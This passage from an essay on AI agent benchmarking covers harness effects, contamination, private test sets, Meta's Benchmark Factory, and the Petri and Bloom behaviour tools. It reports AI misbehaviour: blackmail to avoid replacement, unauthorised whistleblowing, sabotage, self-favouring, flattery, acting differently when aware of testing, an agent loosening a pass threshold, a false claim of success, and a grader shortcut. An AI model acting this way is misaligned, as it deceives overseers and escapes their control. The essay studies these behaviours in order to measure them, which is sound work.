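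Most of the drop came from the time limit. In the full audit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex, and the smaller GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long per task, the gap closed for GPT 5.4 and shrank to about five points for GPT 5.4 mini. The models could do most of the work with either harness but were slower with Terminus-2. At the standard limit, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, although each harness ran a different group of models.

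Neither time limit is right for every purpose. If passengers are waiting in a chat window, the airline cares about speed, so the 20-point gap matters to it. A company that runs coding agents overnight could reasonably ignore the same gap. If an announcement gives only the two scores, neither company can tell which model suits it.

The choice of harness can also decide which model comes first. These are scores for two models on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1:

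| Model | Its developer's harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model runs in its own developer's harness, but Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both use the same harness. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither lead is reliable. Still, a tester who published only one of these results could present either model as the winner. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that the harness can change one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by more than 10%.

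Companies often mix such conditions in a single table. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the launch announcements of four models released in the same week. Several reused competitors' scores from other announcements or from public leaderboards. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same models. Opus 5 leads in both cases, but by 7.3 points in Anthropic's figures and 3.6 in Meta's. Marie could spot the conflict because both companies named the same public benchmark. If each had used a private set, readers would have had no reason to expect the figures to match.

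### How much benchmark papers disclose

Public benchmarks often describe their protocols poorly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two published SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that were about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks and looked for five kinds of information: the exact version and subset of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each kind, and its score is the average.

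The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models. None identified its software environment by a fixed fingerprint, so someone following the same instructions a year later may get different software.

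One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a second person might change two or three of the marks. Changing three of the agent papers' 40 marks by half a point would move their mean by less than 0.04, too little to explain the gap of 0.28. The choice of papers could matter more, since there are only twelve. The question about harnesses, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, raises the agent papers' mean, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that question, and without it their mean would fall to 0.36.

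All twelve benchmarks are public, so any missing protocol is due to habit rather than secrecy. The owner of a private set could publish everything on the list and score higher than any of the eight agent papers. Outsiders also don't make full use of their access to public benchmarks. The Hugging Face guide, as PyTorchKR summarises it, cites a study in which 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score reported by only one organisation.

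### What the builder can choose

Anyone who builds a test set makes choices that can change which model wins, even unintentionally. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set drawn from dozens of existing benchmarks, keeps only tasks that leading agents usually fail. Its makers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three times in each of two harnesses, and a task could stay only if at most 6 of these 18 attempts succeeded. Like any filter of this kind, it favours models that played no part in the selection. Readers can allow for this because the rule is public. If the owner of a private set used the same rule without disclosing it, readers would see only that a new model scored higher.

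Scoring leaves room for choice too. GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) see a good case both for counting these refusals as failures and for leaving those fields out. They published both leaderboards, and an OpenAI model came first on each. With a private set, readers might see only the version the owner preferred.

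Choosing when to stop adding items can also produce a winner by chance. Suppose a team tests two equally good models, checks the result after every 50 items, and stops when the gap is significant at the 5% level or the set reaches 250 items. It will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. A reader who sees only the final set cannot tell that the team checked the results along the way.

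These choices are harder to trust when the builder has an interest in the result. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives examples of private sets in product announcements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming set, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't say what the set contained or how it was checked. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Such figures may track a company's progress well, but they don't show how its model compares with a rival's.

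A developer can bias a private test set towards its own model without being dishonest. If its staff write items about failures they have seen in their model, and then fix those failures, the model will do well on the set. Rival developers never had the chance to fix the same problems in their models.

### Who gets to see private items

Private items become less private once someone uses them. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the instructions there, and then the tools' responses as the agent works. The tester can keep the labels, but the developer's engineers could solve many of the tasks themselves or write similar ones for training. A contract can forbid this, but a breach would be hard to detect.

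This exposure differs between developers. A company receives the items each time someone tests one of its hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model may never see them, because testers can download the model and run it on their own machines. Keeping the items private can therefore give an advantage to the companies that customers test most often.

Google DeepMind has piloted what it calls double-blind evaluation. According to PyTorchKR, the test runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer system, which hides the prompts from the model's owner and the model's weights from the tester. This keeps the developer from seeing the test items, but it doesn't help anyone else check the items' quality.

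### The case against public benchmarks

A defender of private sets can reply that public benchmarks have serious problems too, some of which secrecy would prevent. SWE-bench Verified is the best example. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which OpenAI published with the benchmark on August 13, 2024, presented it as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on the benchmark became a standard figure in product announcements.

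On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It had investigated why progress at the top had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI retired the benchmark because it had faulty tests and descriptions, and because of contamination, since the problems, the fixes and the surrounding code are all on the open web.

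To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. A judge model rated how much specific information came out, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so from a prompt that identified the problem only by its ID.

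This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems during training. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't estimate the effect in points.

Contamination distorts a ranking when it affects some models more than others. Suppose models A and B can each solve 60% of the items unaided, but A has also memorised the answers to a random 10%. A will get all the memorised items right, including the 40% of them it could not otherwise solve, so its score will be 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 64%. A private set that A's developer had never seen would correctly show a tie.

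Developers can also tune their models for a public benchmark without having its answers. Marie points out that a company may run its new model with the newest harness and settings found through a long search, then compare it with older or less favourable results for competitors. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that increase is real progress, but the scores alone don't show how much.

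Flaws are common outside agent testing too. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that many had weaknesses in how they defined what they measured, chose their tasks and scored the results.

These are good reasons not to treat a public score as definitive, but a private score isn't definitive either. Keeping a test set private reduces contamination and makes the set harder to target, but it doesn't correct wrong labels or an unfair choice of items, and it prevents outsiders from finding them. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and many faulty tests still got through. A private set may have fewer known faults simply because fewer people have examined it.

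The benchmark's retirement shows why public access matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility of a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions without its verdicts on individual problems. But because the benchmark was public, outside researchers had already found many of its weak tests, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's word alone that the grading was unreliable.

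### When an in-house test and an index disagreed

An in-house test can still reveal differences that public scores hide. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's public index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

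The tasks, which include planning research, running small experiments and designing graphics, require more judgement than most benchmarks do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical failure from the previous round, in October. The earlier model GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs could easily miss this mistake.

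The result is good evidence that models with similar totals can differ a lot on a particular job. It is much weaker evidence about which model is better in general, partly because the set is small. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With 11 tasks, an average gap of 17 points is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks is below about 25 points.

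A single task can also change the ranking. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it also takes away points that Fable would have earned. If all tasks count equally, a twelfth task on which Fable scored 100% and Astra 50% would have put Fable about four points ahead. Hong and colleagues disclosed the removal, so readers can account for it.

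Splitting the public index by subject shows some differences that are not visible in the total. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lower in software engineering, 164 to 167. Even this breakdown wouldn't have predicted the October tie, so the in-house tasks probably measured something else too.

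GDPx ranked the newer pair in the opposite order that same November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, a gap of about six tasks if all 206 count equally. Both results could be right, because running a research office is different from designing chips or trading shares. An airline that had seen only one of these results might have thought it settled which model was better.

### Compromises between public and private

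Several arrangements keep some items out of training data while letting outsiders check more of the test. The simplest is to hide only the items. The Hugging Face guide recommends publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design even when the tasks stay secret. Readers can then judge the protocol and the stated target, but they still have to trust the owner about the items and labels.

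Independent organisations can hold the secret items and test every company's models themselves. PyTorchKR reports that private sets and tests with withheld answers make up 60% of the October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An independent tester can use the same protocol for all the models, and it has no model of its own to promote. But its customers and funders may still have interests, and its staff can make mistakes. Outside reviewers can't always tell whether a benchmark is sound. In October, Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, but didn't have enough information to judge four others.

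The owner can also publish part of the set. If the owner divides the items at random, outsiders can estimate the share of faulty items in the hidden part from the part they can read. A model that does much better on the public items than on the hidden ones may have trained on the public ones. This check needs a lot of items, because with 200 in each part and a pass rate of about 60%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 10 points. Readers also have to trust that the division was random. SWE-bench Pro, for instance, draws on both public and private code, and tasks from the two sources may differ in other ways too.

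A public benchmark can instead replace its items regularly, as LiveCodeBench and LiveBench do. Developers then have less time to train on each item, and outsiders can still inspect every batch. But scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so testers have to run all the models again after each change. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. Grok 4.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but 3.3 points behind on version 3.0. Outsiders have also had less time to find faults in new items, even though results on these items are often the least contaminated.

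When a test set must stay secret, such as one made of an airline's real conversations, an outside auditor can read it under a confidentiality agreement. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail, including scores on companies' internal sets. The trail would record what reviewers removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the owner did to prevent leaks, and how models score on a cleaner part of the set. The owner could also publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the files, before testing begins, so that the auditor could confirm that nobody changed the items after seeing the results.

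Such an audit lets an outsider catch some errors, but readers have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and one review can miss a lot. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their largely automated method on 34 tasks from an early version of *Harbor-Index*, it flagged 14, and the maintainers confirmed faults in 12. The maintainers' own review found faults the method had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers. A confidential audit adds one more team to the search for faults, while publishing the test set lets anyone search, including the developer of the losing model, who has the strongest reason to look.

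## What can a private or illustrative set show, and how should it be reported?

A test set can support narrower claims even when it can't establish which model is better. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) puts choosing the claim before checking the grader, reporting uncertainty and deciding what to publish. That order makes sense because the claim determines how much evidence the tester has to collect.

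### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This failure can occur | One trajectory in which the agent fails a valid item, and a person's check that it really failed |
| Version B fails less than version A on these items | The same items, harness and grader for both versions, several runs of each, and a paired comparison |
| This model suits our work better | Items sampled from that work and weighted by how common each situation is, a grader with known error rates for both models, and enough items to detect the gap |
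| This model is better in general | Similar evidence for many kinds of work, under a shared protocol that outsiders can rerun and correct |

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a confirmed failure, because a small set can easily miss a rare mistake.

A comparison of two versions covers only the items in the set. If the developers studied failures on those items while writing version B, the claim that B does better may be true but not very useful, so it helps to hide some items from them until the end.

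A private set may be better evidence than any public benchmark when the airline is choosing a model for its own work, because only the airline has its customers' requests. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, having its own tests also lets a team learn a new model's strengths and upgrade within days, instead of facing weeks of testing.

### Meta's Benchmark Factory

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) documents a private case of this kind unusually well. It describes a system at Meta in which a language model builds coding benchmarks for particular groups of the company's developers. Each task is a real change that someone merged into Meta's code. The agent under test receives the change's title and summary, along with the code as it stood just before, and has to write the change itself. The language model supplies the query that selects the changes, the prompt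 and the grading settings.

The five groups had no recorded tests that would fail before a change and pass after it, so GPT-5.5 compared each attempt with the merged change and scored it from 0 to 100. An attempt passed if its score reached a threshold, which was between 60 and 80 in the final sets.

The system builds a set in a loop:

1. The building agent explores the company's records, writes a query for suitable changes, and sets aside about a fifth of the tasks as a holdout.
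2. It runs four models of known relative strength on all the tasks.
3. It separates technical breakdowns from genuine failures, then checks the pass rates against two conditions, which the paper calls *anchors*.
4. If a condition fails, it looks for the cause in the trajectories, edits the set and returns to step 2. After five rounds without success, it rejects the set and a person takes over.

One anchor is the order of the models. For most groups, Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were in the middle, and Opus 4.5 was at the bottom. Each model's pass rate had to be at least 5 percentage points higher than that of every model in a lower tier. The other anchor, difficulty, requires all pass rates to be between 10% and 85%. Neither anchor requires anyone to label individual tasks, so a round of about 480 agent runs can finish in a few hours.

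The agent must try repairing the query first, then the presentation of the tasks, the software and any defective tasks, and must change the pass threshold last. It may not change the grader or the expected order without evidence from outside the set, because it could otherwise satisfy the anchors by adjusting the measurement.

In the team's first group, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. The agent misread the score as a lack of ability and lowered the threshold from 80 to 60. The resulting set passed, but the team later had to retract it.

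The loop eventually produced five accepted sets of 52 to 180 tasks, four of which had needed repair. A person reviewed every acceptance.

### How the accepted sets held up

Three Meta engineers reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks, one engineer per task. They rated 15 tasks good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. They also examined 58 of the grader's verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. With so few tasks, the true share of correct verdicts could be anywhere from 53% to 83%. The engineers also saw the grader's reasoning and the models' names, which may have made them more likely to agree with the grader.

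In all five wrong verdicts, an attempt was marked as failed because it left out details that the task description never mentioned. Most of the arguable verdicts had the same cause. If these errors affect every model equally, they don't change the order of the models, so the anchors can't be used to detect them.

Shahidi and colleagues then froze the sets, drew new tasks with the same queries, and tested configurations that had not been used to build the sets. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gap of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort. In nine of the ten comparisons within single groups, the configuration with the higher overall pass rate also scored higher.

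GPT-5.5 led partly because it finished more often. It produced no output in 7% of its runs, against 10% for GPT-5.4, and its lead shrank to 3.9 points on tasks where both models wrote a patch. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own work. On two companion sets, a Claude grader ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 did but scored them about 11.5 points higher, which suggests the choice of grader affects the scores more than the ranking.

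The pooled result is stronger than any single group could get from its own set. Judging by the width of the interval, a group with 110 tasks, the average here, could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. Such a group would usually have remained unsure whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was better for its own product.

The totals also can't show that GPT-5.5 is the better model, and Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that it is. Its 65.8% is five points above Opus 4.7's best result, but the two ran in different harnesses, and Opus 4.7 produced no output in 12 to 13% of its runs. That difference alone is about as large as the gap.

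### Benchmarks broken on purpose

The team also checked whether it could use the anchors to reject bad sets. It made one set from trivial changes of one to five lines, and used deliberately faulty graders or settings to regrade the attempts on another. The third column shows how many pairs of models from different tiers had average scores in the expected order.

| Deliberate fault | Pass rates | Pairs in order | Anchor that failed |
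|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial changes | 91–95% | 4 of 5 | Both |
| Attempts compared with the wrong task's solution | 0% | 0 of 5 | Both |
| Grader reads only the agent's account of its work | 90–96% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
| Grader has no solution to compare with | 90–100% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
| Score depends only on length | 54–65% | 3 of 5 | Order |
| Pass threshold of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |

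The grader that did not use the code still put every pair in the expected order, probably because stronger models also write better accounts of what they did. It failed only because it passed almost everything, and with a threshold of exactly 94 it would have satisfied both anchors. Ranking models as expected is therefore weak evidence that a grader measures the right thing.

The real grader didn't meet the original conditions in this experiment either. On the 52 tasks with complete results, it ordered all five pairs correctly by average score, but only three of the gaps in pass rate reached 5 points. The team had expected a small sample and set a more lenient rule before regrading. The real grader met that rule, and none of the faulty graders did.

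The team simulated how often a set would satisfy the anchors by chance. They shuffled results between four settings of one model, so that no true order remained, and drew sets of 96 tasks. At most 0.22% of the sets passed, or 1.4% with five attempts. Those attempts were random redraws, but in the real loop each failure is studied before the set is changed, so a meaningless order could well pass more often.

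A more direct test on 142 tasks supports the grader. The grader passed the merged change every time and never passed a patch that only added a comment, a patch from another task, or padding of the right length. It passed patches with only the first half of the changed files 8 to 28% of the time.

### Accepting a set because it gives the expected answer

If a test set must rank Opus 4.7 above Sonnet 4.6 before anyone may use it, using it later as evidence that Opus 4.7 is better would be circular.

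On one group's first set of tasks, Opus 4.7 passed 70% and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent then rewrote the query to select larger changes, of three to six files and at least 50 lines, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. The scores became 67% and 59%, and the new set passed its check. But the first result may have been right that the two models are about equally good at the group's everyday changes, and a manager would want to know that before paying for the more expensive one.

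The only rejected candidate set ranked a bottom-tier model above a middle-tier one in two rounds and again on the holdout. It covered only five projects because of a technical limitation. After the team removed that limitation, a new set passed without repair, but the team had already dropped the bottom-tier model from the comparison and never found out whether the reversal was real.

Shahidi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that the anchors are necessary but not sufficient for a valid set. The anchors also apply only to overall pass rates, so tasks on which a weaker model beats a stronger one stay in the set unless they are defective. The team also once changed the expected order to fit the evidence, moving Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 into the same tier after Sonnet at least matched Opus under three graders and a check that ran the code.

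Meta's team relies mainly on its experiment with new configurations, which is a good answer to the worry that the sets reflect quirks of a few Claude models. Li and colleagues used outside models for the same reason. But Meta's team also expected GPT-5.5 to beat GPT-5.4, and high effort to beat low. A more demanding test would compare models whose ranking nobody knew beforehand, then check the result against an independent measure, such as how often engineers merge each model's work without corrections.

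Circularity matters less when the team compares two versions of one tool. In a demonstration, the system built a 40-task set to test two add-on instructions for the coding tool Claude Code, both with Opus 4.8. One told the agent to narrate its work in Early Modern English, and the pass rate fell from 76% to 66%. With 38 paired tasks, McNemar's test gave *p* = 0.22, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The other told the agent to make no edits and then claim success. The pass rate with this instruction was 0%, and the grader noted the false claim every time.

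Meta cannot release the sets because they contain internal code, but outsiders can repeat the procedure on their own code. The evidence is good enough for Meta to use these sets on its own work, with human review, but much too narrow to show which model programs better elsewhere.

### Eight synthetic spectra

Unlike a private set, an illustrative set can be fully open to inspection but carry hardly any statistical weight. Ghosh (2026), in the Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, counts checking that results support the claims made as part of building an evaluation. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the guide's worked example is a hypothetical physics laboratory that wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra of graphene. A Raman spectrum shows how a material scatters laser light, and the ratio between two of graphene's peaks indicates how many defects a sample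 has.

The Hugging Face team adapted a public task from Terminal-Bench into eight tasks with synthetic spectra, in which the agent is supposed to fit a curve to each peak. Before running any models, the team tried to cheat with a short script that only read off the peaks' heights, and the script gave the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the team made the grader check the fitted values for each peak as well.

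Shao and colleagues distinguish scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which provides evidence that the agent earned that credit in a way that is consistent with the claim. The ratio alone was enough for scoring. The shortcut might be acceptable if the laboratory only ever needs the ratio and the script also works on its real samples, but a result obtained this way does not support the claim that an agent can fit spectra.

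On November 18, 2026, the team ran six models on the tasks, three times each. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 attempts. It left no results file in 11 of those failures and produced a wrong fit in the other two. It therefore passed 46% of all its attempts, but 85% (11 of 13) of those that produced a file. The 46% matters to a laboratory that wants finished work. The 85% is closer to a measure of how well the model fits spectra, although the attempts without a file may have been the harder ones. A developer could see this difference only by reading the trajectories, and would then start by finding out why the file was missing, perhaps by trying another harness.

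Eight tasks are too few to rank six models. If two models were equally good, one of them would beat the other on all eight tasks 2/2⁸ of the time, or about 0.8%. That result would be convincing for a single pair chosen in advance, but six models make 15 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.3%. Even winning all eight tasks is therefore not significant on this test. Treating the 24 attempts as 24 separate tasks would overstate the evidence, because repeated runs add no new spectra.

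The comparison can still show that a particular failure occurs, that the tightened grader catches a known shortcut, and that the procedure works from start to finish. Anyone can check these points because the team published the tasks and the run records.

### Petri and Bloom

Generated tests of behaviour are harder to interpret because there is often no merged change or known ratio to compare the results with. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for exploring how models behave. A researcher writes short *seed instructions*, such as a request to test whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. An auditor model creates the scenario, simulates the users and tools, and adapts to what the model under test does. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other traits.

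Petri is best suited to showing that a failure can occur. In one case study, models acting as agents in fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders without permission. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that models reported less often when they had less autonomy or when the company's leaders weren't involved.

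The first release also compared 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and noted that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested made precise comparisons harder. It considered individual cases of bad behaviour informative regardless of the summary scores.

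Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger comparison, with 181 seed instructions, two auditors and three judges from different companies. Each model received 1,086 scores, but these are far from independent because they came from only 181 scenarios. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

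The choice of seeds also affects models' relative scores. If one model tends to deceive users and another tends to act without permission, adding seeds about deception will make the first look worse overall. Scoring each behaviour separately reduces this problem, but each score still depends on the mix of easier and harder scenarios.

Making the scenarios more realistic changed what they measured, too. Rewriting the seeds and adding a filter to the auditor produced a median 47% drop in Claude models' remarks about being tested. Several models also took fewer surprising actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score could therefore mean better behaviour or less attention to detail.

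Bloom is meant for measurement rather than exploration. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage under instruction and favouring themselves when acting as judges. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per model for each behaviour. Their main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that a judge model scores at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

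To validate Bloom, the team gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user or becoming ever more cheerful. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often. On 40 transcripts that people had scored by hand, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores that had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The team had refined its prompts partly on that judge's mistakes, so the correlation may be somewhat inflated.

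Like Meta's anchors, the hidden instructions create a difference the tester already knows about. Bloom detected large differences well, but that doesn't show that it can rank two models with similar rates.

The team's own experiments show that a ranking can depend on the evaluation settings. The team ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, and measured the consistency of the rankings across settings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them. *W* was 0.66 when the number of example transcripts varied, 0.63 when the length of the conversation varied, and only 0.38 when the evaluating model's reasoning effort varied. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly all the settings, but the other three models changed places, so the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased is much safer than a full ranking.

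The results also depended on which model ran the conversations. For the trait of growing cheerfulness, the altered model and the original differed by about six points when Opus 4.1 ran them and by one point when GPT-5 did. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise anyone who cites a Bloom result to include the configuration file that produced it. They also consider the tool less suitable for checking whether an agent completed a task, or for tests that need identical conditions in every run.

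Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see its results as neutral. Petri now incorporates Bloom, and an add-on can run tests with a model's real system prompt and harness. Independence removes one reason to doubt a comparison, but the results still depend on which seeds someone chooses.

### A reporting template

One page of information beside the score would easily prevent most of the misunderstandings described here. The example below uses the airline's paired results from earlier, in which model A passed 35 of 50 items and model B passed 30.

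| Entry | What the airline might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose between models A and B for the booking agent |
| Target | Following eight booking rules in English text chats |
| Generator model | Model C wrote the requests and played the passengers; an employee wrote the labels |
| Coverage table | All 48 combinations of rule, passenger type and correct outcome, two of them twice; pass counts for each rule attached |
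| Label checks | Two reviewers judged all 100 trajectories (kappa 0.52) and resolved 20 disagreements; the grader then wrongly failed two attempts by each model and wrongly passed none |
| Harness | Our production harness for both models, same tools, ten minutes per item |
| Runs | One per model on each item |
| Intervals | A leads by 10 points, 95% interval roughly −3 to 23, treating items as independent |
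| Exclusions | None; attempts without a reply count as failures |
| Withheld, and why | The items, because we will use them again; one example for each rule is public |

The report should give the pass counts for each rule as well as the average. If all of A's extra passes concern insurance, the airline may prefer to rewrite its insurance instructions and keep the cheaper model. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) argues that a benchmark should produce diagnostic results as well as a mean, and lists missing statistical tests among the common flaws of agent benchmarks.

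The harness entry should give the versions of two kinds of software, because a change to either can change the score. PyTorchKR's summary distinguishes the harness around the model, which is part of the system under test, from the program that launches the runs and collects the scores, which is part of the measurement setup.

A report should give the exact number of exclusions and the reason for them. In the Raman example, dropping the attempts without a file would have raised gpt-oss-120b's pass rate from 46% to 85%. If the airline tried several prompts or discarded an earlier set because the result looked wrong, that should be included in this entry too.

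With the same results, an overstated announcement might read:

> Model A is 10 points better than model B at customer service.

A corrected version would be:

> Model A passed 35 of 50 unpublished synthetic booking requests and model B passed 30, with each model run once per request in our harness. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rates runs from 3 percentage points in B's favor to 23 in A's, so this test doesn't establish which model is better, even on requests of this kind.

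The airline can be more definite about individual failures. If a reviewer confirms that model B read out a spouse's itinerary in one of the 50 conversations, the airline can report the failure and publish the trajectory.
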